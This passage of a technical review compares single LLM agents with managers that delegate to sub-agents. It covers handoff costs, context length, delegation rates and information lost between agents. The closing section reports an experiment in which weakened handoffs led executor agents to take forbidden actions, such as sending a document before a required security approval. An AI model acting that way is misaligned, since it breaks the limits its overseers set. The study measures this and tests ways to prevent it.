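The left side is the handoff tax that one more token would remove, and the right side is the attention tax that it would add. Suppose, for illustration, that h(s) = 6/s, which gives the ledger's 0.02 at 300 tokens. At that length, one more token would remove about 13 times as much tax as it adds, and the best length would be about 1,100 tokens. If each agent carries the note through five steps, the right side becomes 5λ and the best length falls to about 490 tokens.

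The rule assumes that each added token helps a little less than the one before. But a real note may be useless until it includes one essential fact, such as the amount of a payment that a later transaction reverses. Several lengths can then seem best, because adding or removing a few tokens from any of them makes the result worse, but only one is the best overall.

For very long chains, h has to be close to zero, because the chance of success cannot exceed e^(−(L−1)h). For 1,000 one-step agents with h = 0.02, that limit is about two in a billion. Anchan and Sen cite a 2025 experiment in which Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle with one-step agents. Each agent passed on the exact position of every disk, so the next one had everything it needed.

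### Assumptions that could change the result

The model assumes that steps fail independently once context length is fixed. In practice, failures tend to cluster on hard tasks. On a 50-transaction ledger, the single agent's total log-loss is 2.9, which gives a success rate of 5.5 per cent. If half of the ledgers had a log-loss of 0.9 and the other half 4.9, the average would still be 2.9, but the success rate would be 21 per cent. The model can therefore underestimate a single agent's success rate, and Anchan and Sen's single-agent predictions were slightly too low at two of the three lengths they tested.

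Failures also cluster within a run. Sinha and colleagues found that a model can make more mistakes when its context already contains some, so a curve measured on a working agent combines the effect of earlier errors with the effect of context length.

The model also assumes that agents can't recover from mistakes, so a single failed step ruins the task. In practice, an agent that runs tests can often find and repair a mistake, which makes failures less harmful in every design. Anchan and Sen do consider adding a checker at each handoff. If a fresh agent fails with probability e, the checker catches a share q of the failures, and a retry fails with probability r, the failure rate falls to e(1 − q) + eqr. The checker and the retry use tokens that the agent could have used to get the step right the first time. Anchan and Sen only hypothesize that a checker with a fresh context catches more mistakes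 than an agent checking its own work.

Anchan and Sen also assume that h is never negative, although its definition doesn't require this. A note that organises scattered facts well might help the next agent more than the full history would, even after allowing for the difference in length. Xu and colleagues' work on usable information shows why this is possible. If it happens often, the model underestimates the value of a handoff.

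### Parallel branches

Much of the arithmetic for a chain of successors, where each agent replaces the one before, also applies to a manager that stays in place while its sub-agents work side by side. Suppose a task has W independent branches of L steps each. If a single agent works through them all in one context, the log-loss due to accumulated material grows roughly as λk(WL)²/2. With a fresh context for each branch, the total is about W × λkL²/2, which is smaller by a factor of W.

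Suppose a task consists of four separate ledgers of ten transactions each. With the same curve as before, a single agent that works through all 40 transactions succeeds 15 per cent of the time. Four sub-agents, each starting with a 300-token brief, have a combined log-loss of 0.78. Each sub-agent also requires two handoffs, a brief from the manager and a report back. If each of these eight handoffs adds 0.02, the total log-loss is 0.94 and the success rate is 39 per cent, not counting any mistake the manager makes in combining the results.

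The attention tax also applies to the manager. Its context grows by 600 tokens per branch in this example, where reports are 300 tokens long, compared with 4,000 for the single agent.

With parallel branches, a sub-agent's finding passes through only one report on its way to the manager, so it has fewer chances to be lost than a detail passed down the chain. Ao and colleagues show that, under a logarithmic score, the losses along a chain of messages add up. A detail from the first five transactions of a 50-transaction ledger may have to pass through nine notes to reach the last agent. If each note had a 2 per cent chance of dropping it, it would be lost about 17 per cent of the time.

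All of this assumes that the branches are independent. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a graph of its steps to describe how far a task can be divided. An earlier step is linked to a later one if removing the earlier step from the history would make the later action clearly worse. A bridge is a link whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected parts.

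Dividing a run at a bridge, the only dependency linking two parts of the run, provably never increases total context cost, defined as the number of tokens of earlier material in context, summed over all steps. Steps in the second part keep the one step they depend on from the first part and drop the rest of it, so no step has more to read than before. If steps in the second part depend directly on several steps in the first, no single bridge separates the two parts. Checking witness statements against each other would create many such dependencies, while processing separate invoices would create almost none.

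This result covers token use, not accuracy. It assumes that the needed step crosses the bridge in full, with no handoff tax, and it does not count the instructions that every new agent has to read. The proof uses the complete graph, which exists only after the work is done. A manager has to predict the bridges beforehand, and Yuan and colleagues note that wrong predictions reduce the saving.

### A single agent that resets its context

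The crossover formula doesn't require a second agent. A single agent that finishes a branch, writes a note, clears its context and continues from the note has the same context length as a successor and incurs the same kind of handoff tax. Anchan and Sen therefore attribute the advantage on tasks with many branches to context management and treat the second agent as incidental. A fair test of whether sub-agents help by keeping contexts small should include a single agent that resets its own context.

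Sub-agents would still have the other advantages, such as working in parallel. h could also differ between the two designs. An agent that resets itself writes its note after doing the work, with the user's request in its context. A manager writes its brief before the work starts, and the sub-agent writes its report without having seen the rest of the task. But the manager still has its own history when the report arrives, including the reasons for earlier decisions, while the agent that reset has only its note. h is a measured input to the model, so the model can't be used to predict which handoff loses less.

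## Experiments comparing one agent with a manager and sub-agents

Researchers test whether delegation helps by giving the same tasks to one agent and to several. In the experiments so far, one agent usually did at least as well as several on short reasoning problems, but several agents did much better on some long tasks that split easily into separate parts. On office work, the result depended on the model.

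### Extra computation as a rival explanation

A group of agents makes more calls to the model than one agent, and extra calls can raise accuracy even if the agents never communicate. The simplest way to use extra calls is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is kept. In an audit of nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single agent could also answer several times.

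In one of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was correct 67.0 per cent of the time, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A plain vote over five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', was correct 74.7 per cent of the time. After the agents debated the question, they were correct 71.5 per cent of the time. The debating agents' 4.5-point advantage over a single attempt therefore came from making five attempts, which added almost 8 points, while the debate itself lost about 3.

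Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that a gain over a single-agent baseline should count in favour of communication only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource in question, such as tokens or money. If the baseline used no more than the multi-agent system and did at least as well, there is no gain to explain. Experimenters can rarely equalise every resource, because fresh contexts change the number of tokens a system reads even when the amount of thinking stays the same.

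### Short reasoning problems

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and each of five multi-agent designs the same total allowance of thinking tokens. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the design closest to a manager with sub-agents, a planner splits the question into independent subtasks, workers solve them in parallel, and an aggregator combines their answers. In the sequential design, workers take turns, and each reads the earlier outputs. The other designs have agents play different roles, debate, or answer independently before a judge chooses among them. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both benchmarks.

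| Thinking budget (tokens) | One agent | Parallel subtasks | Sequence of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 39.6% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens. That holds for the averages, but there are exceptions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES with 500 tokens, it scored 60.0 per cent as a single agent and 66.0 per cent as a sequence of agents. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 per cent and the ordinary single agent 41.9, although a single agent told to weigh several interpretations before answering scored 45.5.

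A limit of 100 tokens is too low for useful reasoning in any of the designs, and the Gemini models did not keep to it. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking tokens averaged 281 for the sequence of agents and 84 for the single agent. The extra thinking may explain much of the sequence's lead on that benchmark, 65.4 to 36.8 per cent.

At the larger budgets, the multi-agent designs also had the advantage of using more thinking tokens, because single agents seldom reached the limit. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, Qwen3 scored 27.1 per cent as a single agent using 1,462 tokens, and 25.4 per cent with parallel subtasks using 3,510.

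On MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but wrongly as a sequence of agents, and the reverse was true for 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer.

The study's main weakness as evidence about context size is that none of the agents had a long context. They had no documents or tools, only the question and, in some designs, one another's outputs. Even at the largest budget, the ordinary single agent averaged fewer than 1,700 thinking tokens. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of handoffs when a fresh context has almost no benefit.

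The exception was a test in which Tran and Kiela damaged the context, using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. They let the model write its reasoning, corrupted that text, and then asked for the answer. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequence by 24.3 to 21.7 per cent. At 70 per cent, the sequence led by 22.5 to 20.0 per cent. Masking 70 per cent of the words also put the sequence ahead, by about one point, but deleting them did not.

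The reversal may have occurred because the agents in a sequence pass on written results, which were not corrupted along with the reasoning behind them. Random tokens are also a poor model of an agent's crowded history, and the closest match was a version that inserted irrelevant sentences on a related topic. With 30 such sentences, the single agent scored 25.6 per cent, almost the same as its 26.0 with clean reasoning, and the sequence scored 23.3. But 30 sentences add little length, so this does not show how either design would perform with 100,000 tokens of tool output.

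Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six frameworks that design their own teams of agents against a single agent that answered five times and took a majority vote. The reasoning benchmarks covered hard mathematics, graduate-level science, repairs to real software, and research questions that require a series of searches. The single agent was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The frameworks did substantially better only on the mathematics, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

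When Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the generated teams, they found agents with different titles doing the same job, and many teams that in effect answered several times and voted. Such teams add coordination without dividing the work. Their failure is a reason to distrust automatically designed teams, but it provides little evidence about using a sub-agent to read a long document so that the manager doesn't have to.

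### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), covers tasks in which agents use tools and respond to the results. It tested 260 combinations of model, agent design and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The designs were a single agent, a central manager with sub-agents, peers that exchange messages, a mixture of the manager and peer designs, and agents that work separately and merge their outputs at the end. All designs had the same tools, task prompts and computing budget, although Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers the budgets only approximately matched because the shared limit was on iterations.

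On financial analysis, the design with a central manager scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent. On planning in a game, all four multi-agent designs scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than the single agent. On web browsing, the best multi-agent design, in which agents worked as peers, scored 9.2 per cent higher. These are relative changes, so a rise from 30 to 54 per cent correct would count as an 80 per cent gain.

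Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. The parts of a financial analysis can be researched separately and combined at the end. But the steps of a plan constrain one another, so an agent that knows only part of the plan can easily choose a step that conflicts with the rest. To prevent that, the agents must keep each other informed, and their messages use up part of the fixed budget they share. The shared budget was also a problem in business tasks with 16 tools, where each agent had too little left to use the tools well.

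This explanation depends partly on the experiment's setup, which fixed the total budget, so each additional agent left less for the others. That comparison suits someone with a fixed budget, but many users of sub-agents are willing to increase it. The loss on planning might be smaller if each agent had the full budget of a single agent. The planning result also comes from one benchmark, PlanCraft, so it may reflect features of that game as well as of sequential planning.

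Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than 45 per cent of a task set. This threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicts the best design for 87 per cent of configurations it was not fitted to. The study first appeared in December 2025, so the language models behind its main results are also at least a year old. These are reasons not to apply the threshold strictly, which would rule out delegation for much of what current models do.

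A second experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues contradicts a general ceiling of 45 per cent. They wrote 588 problems that suit several agents. Each problem contains tables of share prices for several companies over 30 days and the trades of several investors. The model must work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit or loss, then name the one who would have got there first or last. The calculations for one investor depend on each other, but different investors can be handled in parallel.

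For these problems they designed a system by hand. One agent turns the problem into a structured list of investors, targets and rules. An ordinary Python program then starts two agents for each investor, one to find the relevant prices in the tables and one to calculate using only those prices. The program compares the resulting dates and identifies the winner. The scores below are from the study, as quoted by Anchan and Sen. The single agent again took a majority vote over five answers.

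| Model | One agent | Hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% |

For GPT-5, the hand-designed system cost $554.82 over the whole test, compared with $478.40 for the single agent. This 16 per cent increase in spending is unlikely to explain a rise of 39.5 points. The automated frameworks cost roughly two to five times as much as the single agent and gained at most 6.6 points on the same problems. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the hand-designed system. Anchan and Sen suggest that a weak model fails at the individual steps even in a short context, and that a handoff cannot fix this.

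The paper attributes GPT-5's result to removing a long price table from the agent's context. That is plausible, but the hand-designed system had two other advantages over the single agent. People who knew the form of every problem had worked out the steps in advance, and a Python program performed the final comparison without error. The study did not test a single agent with the same steps and program, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the small contexts. It also did not test whether an agent could decide when to delegate, since the program always started the same sub-agents in the same order.

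### A measured crossover on the ledger task

Anchan and Sen came closest to isolating the effect of a fresh context, by running the ledger task they use as the example in their theory. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and the agent reports the new balance after every transaction. Some transactions refer to an earlier one only by its identifier. For example, a reversal may undo a deposit made three to twelve steps before, so the agent has to find the amount in its context. With filler text, each transaction adds about 400 tokens.

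The experiment compared a single agent working in one growing conversation with a relay of agents. Each agent in the relay processed five transactions, then wrote the next agent a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve amounts. Both systems used gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, with up to 512 tokens of output per transaction, and processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

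The single-agent runs supplied the failure curve.

| Context (tokens) | Transactions the single agent got wrong |
|---|---|
| Below 2,000 | 2.7% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 7.1% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 11.2% |
| 20,000–25,000 | 29.4% |
| 36,000–45,000 | 70.7% |

The same model's arithmetic had held steady in the padded-context pilot, where the added text was irrelevant. Some of the rise comes from earlier mistakes carrying forward. A fee is a percentage of the balance, so after one wrong balance every later fee is wrong, even if the model applies the percentage correctly. Anchan and Sen therefore left fees out of their main analysis, in which the failure rate still rose from 2.1 to 68.2 per cent.

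To measure how a handoff affects accuracy, they took another 100 ledgers, ran the first twelve transactions once, then ran the next five both from the full history and from a note. With the full history, the model got 5.2 per cent of the later transactions wrong. With notes averaging 137, 183 and 255 tokens, it got 3.2, 2.0 and 1.8 per cent wrong. Even the shortest note led to fewer errors than the full history, because it reduced the context from about 6,200 tokens to about 1,600.

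After removing the benefit expected from the shorter context, they estimated the handoff tax at 0.077 for the shortest notes, 0.036 for the middle length and 0.015 for the longest, so longer notes seemed to lose less. But the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent interval for the middle length, which the relay used, runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true tax could be zero or several times the estimate.

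Anchan and Sen calculated from the curve and the tax that the relay should start to do better at ten transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They then compared their predictions with the results. In the predicted and observed columns, a ledger counts as a success if every transaction other than a fee is right and every note carries the balance forward correctly. In the last columns, only the final balance has to be exactly right.

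| Transactions | Predicted, one agent | Predicted, relay | Observed, one agent | Observed, relay | Final balance, one agent | Final balance, relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The relay outperformed the single agent at every length, and every prediction was within nine percentage points of the result. Extra computation does not explain the relay's advantage on the longest ledgers, because at 100 transactions the two systems generated almost the same number of tokens and the single agent read ten times as many. At 20 transactions, the relay generated about twice as much text as the single agent, mostly in its notes, so that comparison is less even.

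The 512-token output limit also affected the single agent more. The single agent reached it on 5.1 per cent of its calls, because it reasoned at greater length as its context grew, while the relay reached it on 0.13 per cent. Excluding every ledger in which a call reached the limit did not change the direction of the results. But this left only 12 pairs of ledgers at 100 transactions, the longest length, so the check is weak evidence there.

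The experiment did not include ledgers shorter than the predicted crossover, where the theory predicts that a single agent would do better. The results therefore fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler claim that handing off always helps on this task. Anchan and Sen also made some analysis decisions after all the runs were complete, such as leaving out the fees. The close match between prediction and result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed everything beforehand, although they did not use the relay's success rates to make the predictions.

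All of these figures come from one small model, run at a low reasoning setting and without a calculator. A stronger model might have a much flatter curve, and an agent that could write a short program could process the whole ledger exactly. The relay also has no manager, and a single agent that reset its context every five transactions could do the same work. The result therefore supports using fresh contexts but doesn't show that a second agent is needed.

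### Input-output contracts

In the relay, the experimenters specified exactly what each note had to contain, but a manager usually has to work out for itself what a sub-agent needs. An input-output contract makes this easier because the description the manager reads then lists what the sub-agent needs before it can start and what it will return.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues pair the skill mentioned earlier, which processes a security scanner's report, with one that runs the scan. The sub-agent that runs the scan saves the full report to disk and returns a count of the vulnerabilities by severity. The manager passes the report's file path to the next sub-agent without having to read the report.

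One experiment used SkillsBench, a collection of 87 long tasks that come with packages of written instructions, to test whether contracts matter. It ran each package both as a skill and as a sub-agent, with the same instructions, so better instructions could not explain an advantage for sub-agents.

Most of the original human-written packages described useful knowledge without specifying inputs or outputs. With these packages, skills matched or outperformed sub-agents on every model. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then produced new packages for 64 of the tasks, with contracts and step-by-step procedures. With these, sub-agents did better, and the smallest models gained the most.

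They also lengthened the starting context by adding descriptions of tools the tasks did not need. Accuracy fell less with sub-agents than with skills as the number of irrelevant tools increased. This is some of the more direct evidence that small contexts contribute to the advantage of sub-agents, because the tasks and packages stayed the same and only the tool descriptions were added.

For stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, sub-agents lowered the peak context on more than 80 per cent of the tasks, but total token use rose substantially. For weaker models, sub-agents lowered the peak less, and sometimes raised it. This is probably because weak models running skills often stopped before finishing the task, which kept their contexts short. A low peak is therefore a good sign only when the success rates are similar.

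The study has two main limitations. It introduced the contracts and the step-by-step procedures together, so the results do not show which of them made the difference. The new packages also came from successful runs of GPT-5.3 Codex on the same tasks, so they exist only for tasks that an agent had already solved, and they may contain much of the solution. A manager facing a new kind of task would have no such package.

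The sub-agents also used more tokens, and no single agent was tested with the same token budget. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proposed rule, some of their advantage could still come from the extra computation. The instructions may also have affected the results, since every agent was told to use the packages whenever relevant and not to solve subtasks on its own. The experiment therefore compares two ways of carrying out a subtask but does not test whether a manager can tell when to delegate one.

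A smaller test with Qwen3.5-9B suggests that a manager should delegate only some tasks to sub-agents. Piriyakulkij and colleagues arranged the packages in a hierarchy, in which the upper levels only direct the agent to the right package below. Results were best when the manager read the upper levels in its own context and ran only the packages that do the work as sub-agents. A package that only points to others has no defined result to return, so running it in a separate context has little benefit.

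### Over- and under-delegation

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether a manager delegates when it should. They prepared 166 office tasks, such as collecting course data and turning it into a spreadsheet and a presentation, and judged in advance that 89 needed sub-agents and 77 did not. The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 tasks on which a model used sub-agents anyway, and the under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which it used none.

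Eight models attempted every task, once as a single agent and once as a manager that could choose from specialised sub-agents, such as a financial analyst and a report builder. In the table, a task counts as gained if the model succeeded only as a manager, and as lost if it succeeded only as a single agent. The change in success rate is in percentage points.

| Model | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in success rate |
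|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 26 | 9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | 20 | 3 | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 16 | 9 | +4.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 26 | 20 | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | 7 | 5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 11 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 15 | 22 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 9 | 45 | −21.7 |

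Ding and colleagues conclude that delegation helps most open models and harms the closed ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But on a simple sign test of the counts, only three of the eight changes are too large to attribute to chance: the gains for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max and the loss for GPT-5.6 Sol. The contrast between open and closed models therefore rests mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result.

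GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on almost every task, and its sub-agents' mistakes often reached the final product. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of its 45 lost tasks, and 14 of Claude Sonnet 5's 22, to errors or unchecked results passed along a chain of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to run sub-agents one after another when they could have worked at the same time.

In the task with the course data, GLM-5.3 had sub-agents read the courses in parallel, then had others produce the spreadsheet, the presentation and an online sheet in parallel. This took 23 steps, counting only the slowest sub-agent whenever several worked at once, compared with 36 when GLM-5.3 worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol called four sub-agents one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 alone.

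Over-delegation by itself does not explain which models lost. Qwen 3.8 Max used sub-agents on 60 per cent of the tasks labelled as not needing them and still had one of the two largest gains. Kimi K3 gained just as much, although it left half of the suitable tasks undivided. These rates also depend on the labels. The researchers judged which tasks offered parallel work or large amounts of reading, but did not test which tasks benefit from sub-agents.

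The manager did not delegate in many of the cases that favoured it, including 24 of the 26 tasks that MiniMax M3 gained. MiniMax also lost 14 tasks without starting a sub-agent, so 38 tasks had a different outcome even though a single agent did all the work in both runs. The manager's longer instructions, which included advice and examples on delegation, may have altered its behaviour. Any changes they did not cause are ordinary variation between runs, which cannot be averaged out with one attempt per task.

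Delegation explains more of Kimi K3's improvement. Of its net gain of 17 tasks, 11 came from the 57 tasks where it used sub-agents. It was also the only model for which delegation lowered the average cost, by $0.40 a task. Delegation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost by $4.20 a task.

Some gains came from keeping material out of the manager's context. When GLM-5.3 had to build a set of pages in the note-taking program Notion, the program returned a series of errors. GLM-5.3 kept all the error messages in its context when it worked as a single agent, but as a manager it left them to a sub-agent and finished more efficiently. Across the eight models, Ding and colleagues count 148 cases like this, in which both designs succeeded but delegation was cheaper or quicker because it kept the manager's context smaller. They credit parallel work with similar savings in 88 more cases and with success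 on 41 tasks that the single agent had failed.

The comparison on those 41 tasks is uneven because each agent could take at most 100 steps. A manager with five sub-agents could therefore use up to 600 steps, while a single agent had to stop at 100. In one task, Kimi K3 ran out of steps alone but succeeded with sub-agents in 67 steps, again counting only the slowest of those working in parallel. With a higher limit, the single agent might have completed some of those tasks too.

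Other conditions may have favoured particular models. All the models ran in Kimi-Code, a harness from the company that makes Kimi K3. Ding and colleagues also used each provider's default reasoning setting, which was medium for GPT-5.6 Sol and the maximum for Kimi K3 and both GLM models. They compared each model's score with sub-agents only to its own score without them, so a lower setting affected both scores. But it might have reduced the score with sub-agents more, because a manager that reasons less might write poorer briefs or accept reports too readily.

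How the harness described sub-agents changed how often a model used them. With only a general explorer and a general editor available, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to delegate on 52.8 per cent of the suitable tasks and delegated unnecessarily on 9.0 per cent of the others. With specialised sub-agents, the first rate fell to 16.8 per cent, but the second rose to 57.1 per cent. Requiring a planning step first gave similar rates of 15.7 and 61.0 per cent. Both changes made the model delegate more often without making it much better at recognising which tasks were suitable.

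Finally, Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a plan they had written for each task, including which sub-agents to start and when. Both error rates fell to about 2 per cent or less. On the tasks where the model delegated, its success rate was still about the same as a single agent's. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13 per cent fewer steps but cost a little over three times as much.

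## Experiments on what is lost between agents

A manager and its sub-agents get information about each other's work only through their messages. Suppose a user asks a manager to move a shop's order records to a new database and rebuild the monthly sales export. The user adds that the export's column names must stay the same because the accountant's software reads them. The manager starts one sub-agent for the records and another for the export.

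Information is lost on the way down when the brief for the export doesn't mention the accountant, so the second sub-agent tidies up the column names. It is lost on the way up when the first sub-agent skips 40 orders that have no date and reports that the move is complete. It is also lost between the sub-agents when the first stores prices in cents and the second assumes euros. Both choices are reasonable, but neither sub-agent saw the other's, so every total in the export is a hundred times too large.

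### Reports that cannot carry the answer

A report can be accurate and still useless to the manager. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If each connector is equally likely to be either type, independently of the other, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent, whatever it has seen. A manager that receives only these two percentages can't tell whether the connectors match, though it could if the agents reported the types they saw.

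To measure this loss, let Y be the answer, S the information all the agents share, U everything they know privately, and P* the exact probabilities they would report. R*(Z) is the lowest expected log-loss that a reader can achieve from S and Z. The reporting loss is

Δ = R*(P*) − R*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

This applies Ao and colleagues' result to messages that contain only probabilities. For the connectors, Δ is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is all the uncertainty there was.

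Agents can report probabilities without losing information about the answer if their observations are independent once the answer is known. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and the prior chance of a fault is 50 per cent. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports 70 per cent, and Bayes' rule combines the reports into 93 per cent. In a task of this kind, applying the rule to reports from two Qwen3.5 models gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

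A fuller version of the connector task added capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, about the same score as always answering "incompatible". When the final reader received the specifications instead, it got all 60 right. Chu and Shen then varied the theoretical loss over nine settings of another task. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty stayed within 0.02 of the prediction. A brief should therefore ask for the facts behind a verdict if another agent holds facts that bear on the same verdict.

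### Omissions that became errors

In another task, one agent held a service manual with 16 or 64 entries, and a second agent held the error code to look up. With messages limited to 64 tokens, using a fixed rule to send as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the second agent sent the code first, both Qwen models answered every question correctly.

This is evidence for letting a sub-agent and its manager ask each other questions, but asking takes more computation. With the larger model, the exchange used about 12,200 tokens per case, compared with 4,700 for the fixed rule. The benefit also depends on the agents asking. A small Gemma model left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and scored 35, against 37 under the fixed rule. A compact encoding that fitted the whole manual into one message worked as well as asking.

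Chu and Shen checked which omissions did harm. When agents took turns discussing the fuller connector task, the larger Qwen model left out the order's temperature requirement in 40 of 60 cases but gave only 7 wrong answers. In all 7, a needed fact was missing, and the same model answered correctly when it had every fact. Many of the other omissions were probably harmless because a mismatched connector already determined the answer. The first agent could have sent all three of its relevant facts within its allowance, but its instructions advised sending at most two. A limit on report length can cause the same loss if the manager sets it before anyone knows which facts matter.

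In the manual task, the smaller Qwen model failed to send the code in 32 of 600 exchanges. The final reader guessed, and 18 of the guesses were wrong. It presented 17 of those 18 as certain, so nothing in those answers showed that information was missing.

Even a complete message did not guarantee a correct answer. With a manual of 1,024 entries in the compact encoding, the larger model received everything but got 3 of 25 cases wrong. It got all 25 right when allowed eight times as much reasoning. All the tasks were synthetic and the models fairly small, so the error rates may not apply to current managers.

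### Briefs that change the task

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested managers that wrote their own briefs for real web searches. Each request asked for several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. Only the sub-agents, which ran on the same model as their manager, could search. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B.

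A single agent and a manager that had to delegate both averaged 77 per cent on facts older than the models' training data. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75 per cent and the manager 66, partly because managers added details from memory. GPT-5 often specified what kind of work a title referred to, and for new books only 4 to 6 per cent of these additions were correct. When asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, it told a sub-agent to find the release year of the song by Lord Huron, and the sub-agent answered 2015, which is correct for the song.

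A single agent also adds wrong details to its searches, but unlike a sub-agent, it still has the user's request in its context when it reads the results. In another case, GPT-5, as the manager, asked its sub-agent for a film called *The Calamity Club*. The search results showed the 2026 novel three times, but the sub-agent guessed 1913, and the manager accepted the answer.

Forbidding such additions would also remove useful ones, such as the author's name that helped one sub-agent find the right book. Copying the user's own words into the brief, next to the manager's interpretation, would at least let the sub-agent notice a conflict between the two, though the experiment did not test this.

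Briefs also leave things out. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build software agents for a simulated client. In their own harness, a manager interviewed the client and a coding sub-agent saw only the manager's written instructions. The exact names of input and output fields went missing in about 10 per cent of builds. The problem was worse for weaker models and absent for the strongest. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of enterprise workflows, lists requests that lack necessary information as a recurring failure. An input-output contract addresses this kind of omission if someone knows in advance which fields matter.

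### Constraints that turn into advice

A handoff can mention a constraint without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a document that nobody may share outside the company before a security review. A reviewer with the full record notes that the approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the document.

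The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations. In every run, the reviewer correctly identified the obstacle. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several conditions, and an executor that could not see the full policy chose an action. The table shows how often the handoff weakened or dropped the constraint and how often the executor chose a forbidden action.

| Handoff | Constraint weakened | Forbidden action |
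|---|---|---|
| Constraint passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summary in a format that keeps the key fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The comparison between handoffs is more informative than these rates, because the permissions were the same throughout. The experimenters chose conditions likely to weaken the constraint, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary managers weaken one. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat caveats as a reason to stop, which probably raised the rate of forbidden actions.

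Sun and colleagues repaired 64 handoffs by adding four items: a label saying that the action must stop, the missing approval, who could grant it, and what the agent could do instead. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. In a separate comparison, adding only the stop label reduced the rate from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding only the missing approval reduced it to 73.4 per cent. The executor usually needed to be told that the missing approval prevented the action, not just that it was missing.

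Telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent without changing the handoff. This protects one action, but any later agent that reads the same handoff still gets the weakened constraint. A manager's easiest precaution is to copy hard constraints word for word into every brief and label them as conditions for stopping.

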